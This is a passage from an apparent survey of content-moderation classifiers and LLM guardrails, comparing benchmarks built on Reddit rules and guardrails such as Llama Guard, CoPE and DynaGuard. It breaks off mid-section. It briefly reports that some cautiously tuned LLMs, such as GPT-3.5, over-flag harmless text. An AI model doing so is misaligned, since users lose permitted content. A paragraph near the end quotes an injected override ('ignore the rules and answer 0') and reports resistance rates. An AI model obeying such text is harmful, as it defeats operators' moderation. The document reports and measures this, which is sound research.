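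To fix this, Zhang and Ren ran the detector on log data and had people sort its flags into correct and incorrect. They removed duplicates from the incorrectly flagged entries, checked them for variety, and added them to the training data as a third class, "neutral", alongside self-harm and the teenagers' posts. *OneShield* (2025), which describes the IBM guardrail system that uses the detector, adds that correctly flagged entries went into the self-harm class. The retrained model chooses among the three classes, and the system then converts its answer to self-harm or not self-harm.

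The retrained detector did far better on the logs, with 82% precision and 93% recall. The logs were the easier test because the new training examples also came from logs. On the submissions, it found every real case, but around two in three of its flags were still wrong. The new data seems to matter more than the third class. A two-class version, which used the false flags as its harmless examples and left out the teenagers' posts, reached 75% precision and 96% recall on the logs.

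Zhang and Ren also tested the detector on public benchmarks. Precision and recall were low, which they blame partly on the benchmarks' labels. The ToxicChat benchmark, for example, gives a self-harm label to a message from someone who wants to encourage his wife to gain weight until she passes 600 pounds. Zhang and Ren call this an annotation error, but another operator might well want such a message flagged and would need to say so in a rule.

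### Whether LLMs degrade too

LLMs also make more mistakes on unfamiliar material, though larger models tend to do better. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) compared models of different sizes that turn text into vectors for a classifier. The larger models were better at detecting veiled hate in datasets they had not trained on. *ShieldGemma* (2024), Google's paper on its fixed-taxonomy guardrail, reports that the larger versions did slightly better than the smallest on new types of harm and new styles of text.

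Training on labels from other datasets can help an LLM with a dataset it has never seen. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) describes a four-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on many hate-speech tasks written as instructions. The researchers left one dataset out of training at a time and tested on it. The fine-tuned model generally did better than the same base model with only a prompt. Adding worked examples to the prompt did not help the base model.

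A prompted general model can be biased toward flagging too much or too little, even though it wasn't fine-tuned on a labelled moderation dataset. Kath and colleagues report that some LLMs trained to follow instructions, such as Flan-T5, flag too little, while LLMs tuned on human feedback to be cautious, such as GPT-3.5, flag too much. Each model's bias ran in the same direction across several datasets and prompts, whereas the BERT classifiers' mistakes depended heavily on which dataset they were trained on. A consistent bias may be easier to correct, since an operator can measure it once and adjust for it.

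Some shortcuts persist in LLM guardrails. Google's team trained ShieldGemma on extra examples meant to make it treat social groups alike, but warns that its verdict may still change when one group's name replaces another's. Specialist language is also a problem. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *ExpGuard* that guardrails built for general conversation leave gaps in fields such as finance, medicine and law, where a harmful request may consist mostly of jargon. They trained a separate guardrail for those fields.

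Fine-tuned encoders have performed well on familiar data. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) cites a comparison by Edwards and Camacho-Collados on 16 text-classification datasets, in which fine-tuned BERT-type models beat LLMs prompted with a few examples on most tasks. Those encoders had been trained on data from the same task as the test, an advantage they would not have under a new rule.

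## Tests on the rules of online communities

Reddit hosts hundreds of thousands of communities, called subreddits, and volunteers moderate each one under rules they mostly write themselves. Rules often conflict between communities. Users may give medical advice on r/askdocs but not on r/bodyweightfitness, and r/RoastMe encourages insults about people's appearance that most other communities would remove. Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025) collected 67,545 unique rules from 5,225 communities for *Reddit Rules and Rulers*.

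Moderators also leave a public record of their decisions. Reddit replaces the text of a removed comment with "[removed]", and moderators often reply to the author and cite the rule. Researchers can therefore compare a model's classifications with moderators' actual decisions under their communities' rules. These records have supplied data for several benchmarks and a public contest run by Jigsaw.

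### Norms recovered from removals

For *The Internet’s Hidden Rules* (2018), Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues saved Reddit comments as users posted them, from May 2016 to March 2017, and checked each one 24 hours later to see whether moderators had removed it. They collected 2.8 million removed comments from 100 large communities. They trained a separate classifier to predict each community's removals, then ran every classifier on all the removed comments to estimate what each community would have done with them. Finally, they grouped communities whose classifiers tended to agree and worked out by hand which norms the comments had broken.

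Some norms applied almost everywhere, including those against personal attacks, racism, homophobia and criticising the moderators. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) lists eight such norms, based on comments that counted as violations in at least 85 of the 100 communities. Other norms applied only in some groups of communities, such as those against personal anecdotes or comments that only say thanks. A few applied in just one community. Moderators of r/AskScience, for example, removed comments that used high-school science to explain new discoveries.

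The disagreement *D* between communities seems to be small for the norms that apply almost everywhere. But this study measured agreement between classifiers, not between moderators. Moderators on r/AskScience never ruled on comments from a basketball forum, and a classifier trained on their removals may have learned shortcuts like the football vocabulary in the Twitter data.

Most of these norms were also missing from the communities' written rules, and about half of all subreddits had no explicit rules at the time. An LLM guardrail given only the written policy would have had no text to apply in those cases.

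### Predicting violations of written rules

In *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations*, Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2021) matched removed comments to the rules they broke by searching for moderators' replies that gave a rule's number or quoted its text. Their dataset, NormVio, has about 20,000 removed comments from about 3,200 communities, and 32,000 comments that moderators left up in the same discussions. Only 55% of the removed comments broke rules on incivility or hate speech. The rest broke other rules, such as those on spam, formatting and staying on topic.

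Perspective API missed 42% of the violations, even with a separate toxicity score threshold tuned for each type of rule. A classifier trained only on the dataset's incivility and hate speech violations missed 34%.

The researchers then fine-tuned BERT-based classifiers for nine types of rule. Putting the community's name and a short description before the comment helped more than adding the earlier discussion. For example, a classifier labelled a comment on r/classicwow that called someone a "stupid idiot" as harassment, but changed the label to incivility when the community's name was included. This matched the moderators' decision, since r/classicwow has no separate harassment rule. The best model reached an average F1 of 0.79, but the researchers split the comments at random, so the same community could appear in both training and test data. The score therefore doesn't show how well a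 classifier would do on a community that wasn't in its training data.

Ye, Sikka and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Content Moderation*, separated the effect of changing platforms from that of changing what the labels mean. They collected 1.8 million comments from 56 communities in English, German, French and Spanish, and checked a week later which ones moderators had removed. They then tested classifiers trained on tweets to detect offensive language. One trained on OLID had a macro-F1 of 0.81 on tweets and 0.79 on Reddit comments that the researchers had labelled for offensiveness, but only 0.48 when predicting which comments moderators removed.

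That last figure exaggerates the problem. Moderators removed fewer than 2% of comments, and even classifiers trained on 1.3 million of these decisions scored only 0.50. A fairer measure is the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random removed comment above a random kept one. It does not depend on how rare removals are, and guessing gives 0.5. The offensive-language classifier reached 0.61, and the best classifier trained on removals reached 0.67. Training on the right labels helped, but a single classifier that received neither the rules nor the community's name still performed weakly.

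Most removed comments were not offensive. The offensive-language classifiers gave 82% of them an average score below 0.5. One comment on r/minecraft, which told a user to contact a support account on Instagram, scored 0.01. Moderators probably removed it as promotion.

The classifier trained on English removals worked about as well on comments machine-translated into English, with an AUC of 0.71 for German, 0.72 for French and 0.64 for Spanish. None of those communities were in the training data, so the classifier had probably learned what moderators remove almost everywhere and little about any one community's rules.

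Ye and colleagues also tried pooling comments from similar communities. Adding r/islam to r/judaism raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.68, but the test comments changed along with the training comments. With a second encoder, adding r/anime to r/naruto cut the AUC from 0.64 to 0.31. These results vary too much to show which communities can share a classifier.

Over seven and a half months, moderators edited fewer than 0.93% of the rules per week. At that rate, a community with ten rules would make at most about five edits a year. Many edits changed only punctuation or capitalization, but a few changed what a community allowed. For example, r/antiwork replaced "No politicians, no CEOs" with "No politicians, no employers, no landlords, no cops".

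### Where written rules and removals part

In *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025), Kim, Beniwal and colleagues compared trained classifiers with an LLM that was given the rules. They used removed comments that Chandrasekharan and colleagues had collected from 97 communities, and added an equal number of comments that moderators had left up. *Watch Your Language* (2023) described a similar set-up, in which an LLM was prompted separately with the rules of each of 95 communities.

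| Model | What it had for each community | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | Its own training set | 0.81 |
| BERT | Nothing (trained on pooled comments) | 0.73 |
| ChatGPT | Name | 0.70 |
| ChatGPT | Written rules | 0.68 |
| ChatGPT | Nothing | 0.56 |
| Llama Guard 2 | Name | 0.18 |

Training a separate BERT model for each community raised the score by 0.08, which is a rough estimate of how much a shared classifier loses without information about where a comment came from. But the separate models used a median of about 18,000 training comments per community, whereas ChatGPT had no examples.

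Two details of the test put the written rules at a disadvantage. Given only the community's name, ChatGPT had to say whether moderators would delete the comment, but given the rules, it had to say whether those rules prohibited the comment. The labels record what moderators deleted, so they match the first task better. Reddit's API also supplies only a community's current rules, so ChatGPT probably judged removals from 2016 and 2017 by rules that were years newer.

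The rules did help in some communities with unusual standards. They raised ChatGPT's F1 from 0.32 to 0.48 on r/fantasyfootball and from 0.57 to 0.70 on r/Games, but BERT still scored higher, at 0.82 and 0.85 respectively.

To find out what the trained classifiers had learned, the researchers built a version of BERT that can estimate how strongly any phrase predicts removal in a given community. They trained it by splitting each comment into two parts, scoring the parts separately and adding the scores. On r/fantasyfootball, the high-scoring phrases included "should I use" and "thinking about starting". These fit a written rule against separate threads about a user's own team, though the data did not show whether the comments came from such threads.

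On r/Games, the names of some games and companies scored high. The researchers read the comments and found that moderators had often removed criticism of game companies, though neither "be civil" nor a rule against low-quality comments clearly forbids it. Place names such as "Utah" also scored high, apparently because moderators were unusually strict about off-topic comments.

The classifiers learned some patterns that few communities would want as written rules. The researchers had chatbots write 50 comments that used the word "mod" without criticising anyone, and 16 of 60 community classifiers flagged all 50. In 16% of communities, moderators had removed more than 90% of the comments in the dataset that mentioned "mod". But half of the comments in the dataset are removed ones. If moderators remove 5% of all comments, as Kim and colleagues estimate, a 90% removal rate in the dataset corresponds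 to removing about a third of the comments that mention "mod" on the live site. A classifier that learns this pattern gets a better score.

### Predicting what a community values

*VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise the comments a community likes, rather than those its moderators remove. It used 75,000 comments from 15 communities, also dating from 2016 and 2017. Half had vote scores in the top 5% for their community, and half in the bottom 70%. No model received the community's rules, so the benchmark doesn't test rule-following, but it compares encoders and LLMs on another standard that varies between communities.

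| Model | AUC, comment only | AUC with community description and parent comment |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, one per community | 0.74 | |
| ModernBERT, pooled | 0.73 | |
| Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuned | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 4B, fine-tuned | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Toxicity score, reversed | 0.45 | |

ModernBERT is a newer encoder of the BERT family. In this test, it also received measurements of each comment's language, such as sentiment. The researchers adapted Gemma and Qwen, two small LLMs with four billion parameters each, by training a small set of added weights. Both outperformed GPT-4o, a far larger model, even when they were given only the comment. Adding three labelled examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o's score from 0.58 to 0.60, and asking it to reason step by step did not help.

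With a plain prompt, the LLMs rejected more than 80% of the comments that communities had valued. The researchers read 150 of GPT-4o's errors and found that it often marked down swearing, short jokes and references that only members would understand. The model seems to have applied a general idea of a good comment instead of the community's own.

The prompted LLMs answered only yes or no, which puts them at a disadvantage on AUC because it rewards finely graded scores. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and larger models released since may do better. Training a separate ModernBERT for each community gained only 0.01 over a pooled encoder, a smaller advantage for local training than Kim and colleagues found. This may be because a pooled encoder can often guess the community from the subject of a comment.

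### Naming the broken rule

*PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that gives the model a community's full list of rules. It covers 13,371 violations in 1,989 Reddit communities, with 2,885 different rules and nine languages. The researchers used a language model to match each moderator's reply to the most similar rule, and a second model to check that the reply cited that rule as broken. They paired each violating comment with one from the same discussion that moderators had left alone.

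For each comment, the model must pick the broken rule from the list or answer "no rules broken". A model that always gave the latter answer would be right half the time. The researchers tested GPT-5.2, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, and gave it more context in stages, starting with the rules and the community's description.

| What GPT-5.2 received | Accuracy | Violations matched to the right rule | Harmless comments cleared |
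|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | 55.0% | 40.9% | 69.2% |
| Plus earlier discussion | 56.2% | 42.8% | 69.7% |
| Plus original post | 57.3% | 42.2% | 72.4% |
| Plus labels showing who wrote what | 57.7% | 43.3% | 72.1% |
| Plus images | 57.6% | 42.6% | 72.7% |

These results are for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort. All the added context together raised accuracy by less than three points. The open models tested, from the Qwen3-VL family, scored between 37% and 52%, and the versions trained to reason at length did worse than the ordinary ones.

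Comparing GPT-5.2 with the 50% baseline understates its performance. The baseline always answers "no rules broken", so it catches no violations, while GPT-5.2 picked the exact rule for about two in five. When the researchers counted violations twice as heavily as harmless comments, GPT-5.2's accuracy with full context fell to 52.6% and the baseline's to 33.3%, so GPT-5.2's lead more than doubled.

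The test also requires the model to pick the same rule the moderators cited. On r/santamonica, a user wrote "You must work for Dell" and added a crude insult about Dell. The moderators cited the rule against calling people paid shills. GPT-5.2 chose the rule on respecting other users and got no credit, although it had correctly judged that the comment broke a rule.

Clearing only 73% of the harmless comments is a more serious weakness. On a site where 2% of comments break a rule, the same error rate would produce about 268 false flags for every 1,000 comments, only 20 of which would be real violations. The error rate might be lower in ordinary use, because the harmless comments in PluRule come from discussions where someone had broken a rule, and they tend to have low vote scores.

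GPT-5.2's accuracy was 69% for civility rules and 63% for rules on self-promotion, which many communities share. It was 56% for spoiler rules, which a toxicity score cannot enforce. Accuracy fell to 47% for rules that require evidence, 44% for relevance and 43% for low-effort comments, and was lowest, at 30%, for rules about location. GPT-5.2 therefore did best on much the same content that toxicity classifiers already cover, even though it had every community's rules in its prompt.

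### Adding past decisions to the rules

In October 2026, *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla) tested two models, Jev and Laya, on PluRule. These "System One Models" accept instructions and rules in ordinary language, as LLMs do, but return a choice from a list or a probability instead of generating text. The study reprints the GPT-5.2 results for comparison but tests no newer general-purpose LLM, so it doesn't show whether later ones do better.

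The researchers ran each model with the written rules alone, then added the five most similar past comments from the same community and the moderators' decisions on them. In the six largest communities, these examples raised Jev's accuracy from 52.7% to 65.1%. Nearly all of the gain came from violations. Jev matched 62% of them to the right rule, up from 37%, and cleared about the same share of harmless comments as before. When the researchers took past decisions only from the official training data and tested on separate comments, accuracy rose by a similar 11 percentage points.

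On PluRule's full test set, accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 53.6%. One likely reason is that 1,128 of the 1,989 communities have no training examples, so there is nothing to retrieve for about two-fifths of the test pairs. A new community would have the same problem. Laya improved little on the full test set and got slightly worse in the large communities, so past decisions do not help every model of this kind.

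In a test on Facebook's hate-speech policy, past decisions seemed to matter more than the rule text. Jev had to assign sentences to 41 categories or to none. It was right 29% of the time with the written policy alone, and 52% with past decisions added. When the researchers removed the policy and replaced the category names in the past decisions with arbitrary codes, Jev was right 53% of the time, though the task was easier because it had fewer categories to choose from. Even so, Jev could do much of this task by comparing a sentence with earlier ones, as the precedent system on Xiaohongshu does. Past decisions also improved its results on Bluesky posts.

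### How far noisy labels limit the scores

A comment that moderators left up may still break a rule. Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, looked for violations of eight widely shared norms in 97 large communities. They used classifiers to find candidates and paid people to check a sample. Moderators had removed about 5% of the violating comments in 2016 and 2017, and about 11% in December 2020.

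A model that flagged exactly the comments that broke those norms would have a precision of only 5% in the earlier period and 11% in the later one if it were scored against removals on the live site. Violations that moderators missed matter much less on a balanced test set. Around 6% of the comments that moderators left up in 2016 and 2017 broke one of the norms, so with equal numbers of removed and kept comments, a perfect model would still reach an F1 of about 0.97, assuming every removal was justified. Missed violations of these norms therefore explain little of why ChatGPT scored only 0.68 in Kim and colleagues' test. Moderators may enforce local rules even less consistently, but this study did not measure that.

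Some removals are hard to explain from the comment alone. In a sample of 1,000 removed comments, Ye and colleagues found 477 that both their offensive-language classifiers and their moderation classifier classified as harmless. Some of these comments probably broke a local rule, some may have been unacceptable only in the context of the discussion, and others may have been removed by mistake. Missing context does not seem to be the main difficulty for GPT-5.2, since its performance improved little when it was given the full discussion. But PluRule leaves out users' histories, and without them no model can detect a banned user who has returned under a new name.

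PluRule's labels reflect what moderators wrote. Three of the researchers read 100 moderators' replies and agreed with the benchmark's label about which rule was cited in 96 cases. This does not show that the moderator was right, or that a second moderator would have cited the same rule. The benchmark's rules are from November 2025, while its comments are from 2005 to early 2023, so some communities may have added or changed rules in between.

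Moderators of the same community can also disagree, especially when a rule is broad. Kachwala and colleagues cite earlier work on this but don't say how often it happens, and the datasets in these tests record only one outcome per comment. The disagreement bound applies to two moderators as it does to two rules. If two moderators would disagree on 20% of the comments in a test set, and each had decided a random half of the set, no model could average more than 90% accuracy.

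The labels allow scores well above those of the prompted LLMs. BERT reached an F1 of 0.81, while ChatGPT with the written rules reached 0.68 on the same labels, and Jev gained 12 points in the large communities without any change to the labels. However, part of BERT's lead comes from learning moderators' habits. When moderators remove a neutral remark about "mods" that no rule forbids, a model that applies the written rules correctly is marked wrong for leaving it up.

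## How LLM guardrails are trained to read rules

Most of the LLMs that researchers tested on Reddit's rules had no special training in moderation. Developers have tried to improve on this by fine-tuning LLMs on labelled examples, as they do with encoder classifiers. An LLM trained this way can still apply one fixed standard, whatever rule is in its input. Whether it does depends largely on how much the rules in its training data varied.

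### Prompted general models

A prompted general model has only its general training in following instructions to rely on. For the game forum, the input might be:

> Answer 1 if the post breaks the rule and 0 if it does not. Rule: do not explain how to cheat in the game. Private bug reports to the developers are allowed. Post: "You can see through walls on this map if you swap the texture file before the match loads."

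How well an LLM applies a written policy depends heavily on the model. Chakrabarti and colleagues gave several models written policies on harassment. All of GPT-4o's flags were correct, but it found only 17% of the violations. Llama 3.1, with eight billion parameters, found 87% of them, but only 35% of its flags were correct. An operator who switched between them without changing the policy would get very different moderation.

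### Fixed-taxonomy guardrails

In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) set out to improve on tools such as Perspective API, partly because each of those tools enforced a single fixed policy. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to check users' messages to a chatbot and the chatbot's replies. Without fine-tuning, the model gave malformed answers on a public test instead of "safe" or "unsafe".

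Llama Guard's input has four parts: the task, a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, the conversation, and the output format. For the cheating tip, a shortened version would be:

> Check the user's message for unsafe content in these categories. 1: Violence and hate. 2: Sexual content. 3: Criminal planning. Message: "You can see through walls on this map if you swap the texture file before the match loads." Write "safe" or "unsafe". If it is unsafe, list the categories on a second line.

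The full list has six categories, and none covers cheating in a game, so the right answer is "safe". In an example from the paper, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The user's message is safe, but the reply is unsafe under the criminal planning category.

Meta's in-house testers labelled 13,997 messages and replies under the six categories, and the researchers used three-quarters of them for training. Each training example consists of a policy *p*, a text *x* and a correct answer *y*. Fine-tuning adjusts the model to reduce the average of

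loss = −log P(*y* | *p*, *x*),

which is small when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. If *p* is the same in every example, a model that ignores it can reach as low a loss as one that uses it. Training then gives the model no reason to use the policy, and the result may be an *f*(*x*) with a longer input, just like an encoder classifier.

Inan and colleagues randomly removed categories from the list during training, and relabeled a text "safe" when they removed the categories it violated. Llama Guard therefore had to learn to check which categories were on the list. But the category descriptions all came from a single set of guidelines, so a model could do well on this data by learning six fixed categories of harm and checking which names were listed. Such a model could enforce 63 combinations of those categories, but not a ban on spoilers or a new definition of hate speech.

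The researchers tested whether Llama Guard could adapt by running it on a dataset that OpenAI had labelled under its own categories. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect model. The score was 0.837 with Llama Guard's own categories in the prompt, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories and short descriptions, and 0.872 when the prompt also had two to four examples per category.

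The researchers concluded that adapting the model through the prompt works. But the gain of 0.01 from replacing the categories is weak evidence, because the test only measured whether the model could detect harmful text, and two lists of common harms will mostly cover the same texts. Llama Guard did worse when it also had to name the right category, partly because it does not distinguish between OpenAI's categories for hate, hate that calls for violence, and violence.

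*ShieldGemma* describes a simpler input with one harm at a time. The prompt states a principle, such as a one-sentence ban on hate speech, and asks whether the text violates it. The score comes from the probabilities of the two possible answers:

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

Google trained the model on 10,500 examples, most of them synthetic, using one definition for each of six types of harm. Three people labelled each example.

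*WildGuard* (2024) describes a guardrail trained for three fixed tasks: detecting harmful requests, harmful replies and refusals by the chatbot. The paper reports that the guardrail matches or outperforms GPT-4 on all three, but none of these tasks involves applying an operator's own rules.

### CoPE's contradictory examples

Chakrabarti and colleagues designed the training data for their guardrail, CoPE, so that a model could not do well by ignoring the policy. The same text appears many times, under policies that require different answers. CoPE's data does not cover games, but a set of examples for the cheating tip might look like this:

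| Policy | Correct answer for the cheating tip |
|---|---|
| Posts may not mention cheating | 1 |
| Posts may not explain how to cheat | 1 |
| Posts may not sell cheating software | 0 |
| Posts may not accuse other players of cheating | 0 |
| Posts may discuss cheating but may not threaten anyone | 0 |

A model that ignores the policy does best on this text by always answering 0, and it is still wrong in two cases out of five. If a share *q* of the policies forbid a text, such a model's error rate on that text is at least the smaller of *q* and 1 − *q*. This is the same disagreement bound as before, but here the developers create the disagreement on purpose. A model that only memorises which texts people usually find offensive still has a large error, which it can reduce only by using the policy.

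The researchers wrote policies in seven areas, including hate speech, self-harm and drug sales. For each area, they started with a moderate policy and wrote four variants, from very permissive to very strict. In some areas, they then made three to five small changes to each of these policies, such as removing one group from a list of protected groups. They kept the rest of the wording the same, so the model had to detect the missing group. This produced about 15 to 25 policies per area.

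The method works only if each policy gives one clear answer. If a policy vaguely bans "offensive" content, a model can often be right by relying on a general idea of what offends people. The researchers also avoided rules that depend on whether a claim is true or what the writer intended, which excludes many real rules on misinformation and fake reviews.

To help find unclear wording, the LLM Claude 3 Opus reworded each policy without changing its meaning. SafetyKit, a moderation tool built on GPT-4, then labelled the same texts under both versions. People reviewed the texts that received different labels and revised the policy. The process was repeated until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 90%.

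This saved a lot of work, but it means an LLM supplied most of the labels. If GPT-4 made the same mistake on both versions, the labels matched and nobody reviewed them. The researchers' own test sets came from the same process, so a model that repeated the mistake would be scored as correct.

CoPE is Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 plus a small set of added weights that the researchers trained. It takes any policy and text and outputs a single token, 0 or 1. The researchers tested it on texts and policy variants kept out of training, and on Ethos, a hate speech dataset from another team.

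| Test | CoPE F1 | GPT-4o F1 | Llama Guard 3 F1 | ShieldGemma F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91% | 87% | 74% | 80% |
| Toxicity | 90% | 75% | | |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% | 60% | 85% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% | 73% | 78% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% | | 52% |
| Hate speech (Ethos) | 84% | 84% | 83% | 82% |

Blank cells mark guardrails whose categories did not cover the subject. On Ethos, all four models score within two points of each other. On the researchers' own hate speech test, where the definition varies, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 score 11 and 17 points below CoPE. We would expect this gap if those two models apply a fixed definition of hate speech, but the two tests also use different texts, and CoPE had trained on texts similar to those in the researchers' test.

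The researchers don't know whether CoPE's lower score on harassment comes from inconsistent labels or a harder subject. GPT-4o's score of 30% is odd, since a tool built on the closely related GPT-4 helped produce the labels. SafetyKit processes each text in several passes, so how an operator sets up a general model may matter as much as the choice of model.

The held-out policies were also variants of policies that CoPE had trained on, so the results show that CoPE can apply a new definition of hate speech, but not how it would handle a rule on spoilers. All the tests were in English.

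### DynaGuard's 40,000 policies

Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained *DynaGuard*, a guardrail, on rules that mostly have nothing to do with harm. They cite a case in which Air Canada had to pay refunds that its chatbot had offered by mistake. A guardrail that checks only for harms such as violence and hate would not have stopped the chatbot. DynaGuard checks chatbot conversations instead of forum posts.

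The researchers wrote about 500 rules by hand and used LLMs to expand them to 5,000. The rules include "Do not discuss religion" and one that allows returns only for orders from the last 60 days. The researchers combined these into 40,000 policies, with a median of about four rules each. LLMs then wrote conversations in which a chatbot follows or breaks a policy.

GPT-4o labelled the conversations one rule at a time, because LLMs are most reliable when they judge a single rule. DynaGuard has to judge the whole policy at once and report a violation if the chatbot broke any part of it, so its training labels combine GPT-4o's single-rule judgments into one judgment on the whole policy. People checked 743 of the more difficult examples and agreed with 92.6% of the labels.

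The test set, DynaBench, has 543 examples that the researchers planned by hand, with rules that do not appear in the training data. In one, a gym's policy forbids revealing when members have appointments. A user asks for times before noon if a certain member is training on August 15, and for times after noon otherwise. The chatbot offers 9 a.m. and 10 a.m., which reveals the appointment. In another, the policy bans tax-haven topics such as shell companies. The chatbot recommends a Cayman Islands firm that sells seashells, which does not break the policy. A model that looks for suspicious words could easily get both wrong.

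Training had two stages. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3, an open LLM, on 40,000 of their own examples and 40,000 from existing safety datasets. In a third of the examples, the model also learned to write out its reasoning before the verdict. The second stage was reinforcement learning on 11,000 examples, with a method called GRPO. For each example, the model generates eight answers, and the training program compares the reward *r* for each answer with the group's average:

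advantage = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation.

Suppose a correct verdict gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, and two of the eight answers are correct. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. The program makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

| Model | Kind | Average F1 on six safety benchmarks | F1 on DynaBench |
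|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Fixed-taxonomy | 72.1% | 13.1% |
| WildGuard | Fixed-taxonomy | 80.0% | 20.9% |
| ShieldGemma | Fixed-taxonomy | 54.0% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Prompted general | 68.8% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Prompted general | 76.9% | 70.1% |
| DynaGuard-1.7B | Policy-adaptive | 79.5% | 65.2% |
| DynaGuard-8B | Policy-adaptive | 81.1% | 73.1% |

WildGuard beat GPT-4o-mini on the safety benchmarks but scored 49 points lower on DynaBench. The fixed-taxonomy guardrails received the policy; for Llama Guard 3, the researchers added it as a fifteenth category, "Policy Violations". The guardrails still did worse than Qwen3-8B, which had no moderation training. Their scores varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 19 points for WildGuard and 12 for ShieldGemma, so their ranking means little. This variation is too small to explain the gap between them and DynaGuard-8B.

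Models of different sizes and origins are hard to compare, so the researchers also trained one model, Qwen3-4B, on different data.

| Training data for Qwen3-4B | F1 on WildGuard's safety test | F1 on DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 26.7% |
| Safety datasets only | 79.6% | 33.3% |
| Varied policies only | 68.0% | 75.4% |
| Varied policies only, verdicts without reasoning | 53.2% | 75.9% |
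| Half of each | 77.2% | 66.7% |
| Half of each, with twice as many examples in the first stage | 74.5% | 71.8% |

The paper's best evidence on why some guardrails follow rules comes from comparing two kinds of training data. Training on safety data nearly doubled the model's score on the safety test but added only seven points on DynaBench, while the same amount of training on varied policies added 49. The safety examples also came with written policies, but these were all about harm, such as a ban on hate speech.

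The model trained only on verdict labels did as well on DynaBench as the one that also had reasoning examples and reinforcement learning. Encoder classifiers also train only on labels, but this model's training inputs included thousands of different policies. Reasoning helped on the safety test, which was unlike anything in that training data.

However, DynaGuard's training data does not systematically pair each conversation with other policies that would change the answer, which is the feature that makes CoPE's data convincing. LLMs wrote each DynaGuard conversation to fit a particular policy. A violation written this way may be obvious enough for a model to spot without reading the rule, and other researchers have found that DynaGuard fails when they remove rules from the policy.

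DynaGuard-8B also does worse than guessing on some kinds of rule. It was wrong on 73% of the DynaBench examples that required factual knowledge, 61% of those with multi-clause rules and 53% of those that involved counting. The weakness on multi-clause rules matters most for content moderation, where policies are full of conditions and exceptions.

DynaGuard-8B did moderately well on rules from outside the project. These came from IFEval, a public benchmark of writing instructions, with each instruction serving as a policy. Ministral-8B, a small LLM, failed to follow its instructions in 232 of 541 cases. DynaGuard-8B caught 157 of these failures and wrongly flagged 43 of the 309 correct answers, for an F1 of 73%.

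### Reasoning in gpt-oss-safeguard

gpt-oss-safeguard generates its reasoning before its verdict, whereas CoPE answers with a single token. For the cheating tip, gpt-oss-safeguard might check the forum's definition of a cheat, conclude that swapping a texture file changes the game's files, and rule out the exception for private bug reports because the post is public. It would then answer 1. The model generates each step from the text that includes its earlier steps, so the verdict can draw on earlier conclusions.

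OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, the earlier internal version of gpt-oss-safeguard, by reinforcement learning on policy-labelling tasks, rewarding it for reaching the same judgements as human experts. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) does not report how many policies or examples went into training the public models. It also doesn't include an experiment like Hoover and colleagues', so it can't show whether varied policies or reasoning account for the models' performance.

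In OpenAI's main test, the model received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if the model was right about all of them.

| Model | All policies correct | F1 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation data | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
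| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, before moderation training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, before moderation training | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

A score of 46.3% can reflect much higher accuracy on each policy, because an answer counts only if the model judges every policy correctly. If a model judges each of *k* policies correctly with probability *a*, and its errors are independent, it gets all of them right with probability *a*ᵏ. With ten policies, 46.3% would correspond to 93% accuracy on each, and the untrained model's 32.5% to 89%. OpenAI does not publish the number of policies, so the real figures could be higher or lower.

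Moderation training raised scores by 11 to 14 points on the multi-policy test but by only 2 to 4 points on the other two tests. This is consistent with the model having learned to apply policies. But the multi-policy test used OpenAI's own policies and labels, and the training may have covered similar ones.

OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including policy language that does not match the policy supplied. Before passing the reasoning on to a user, a moderator should check that any rule it cites is in the policy.

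Another risk is that a user could put instructions in a post, such as "ignore the rules and answer 0". OpenAI tested both gpt-oss-safeguard models with messages designed to make them print a forbidden phrase. The smaller model resisted 51% of the time, down from 64% before moderation training, and the larger model resisted 73% of the time, down from 78%. These tests used the models as chatbots, which OpenAI advises against, so the rates may differ in moderation. A user can also fool an encoder classifier with unusual wording, but can't exploit instruction-following training, because the classifier has none.

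### Shieldstral's yes-or-no questions

Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, turn each rule into a yes-or-no question. Their guardrail, from the French company Mistral, has three billion parameters and handles images as well as text. Its input has three fields, which for the game forum might be:

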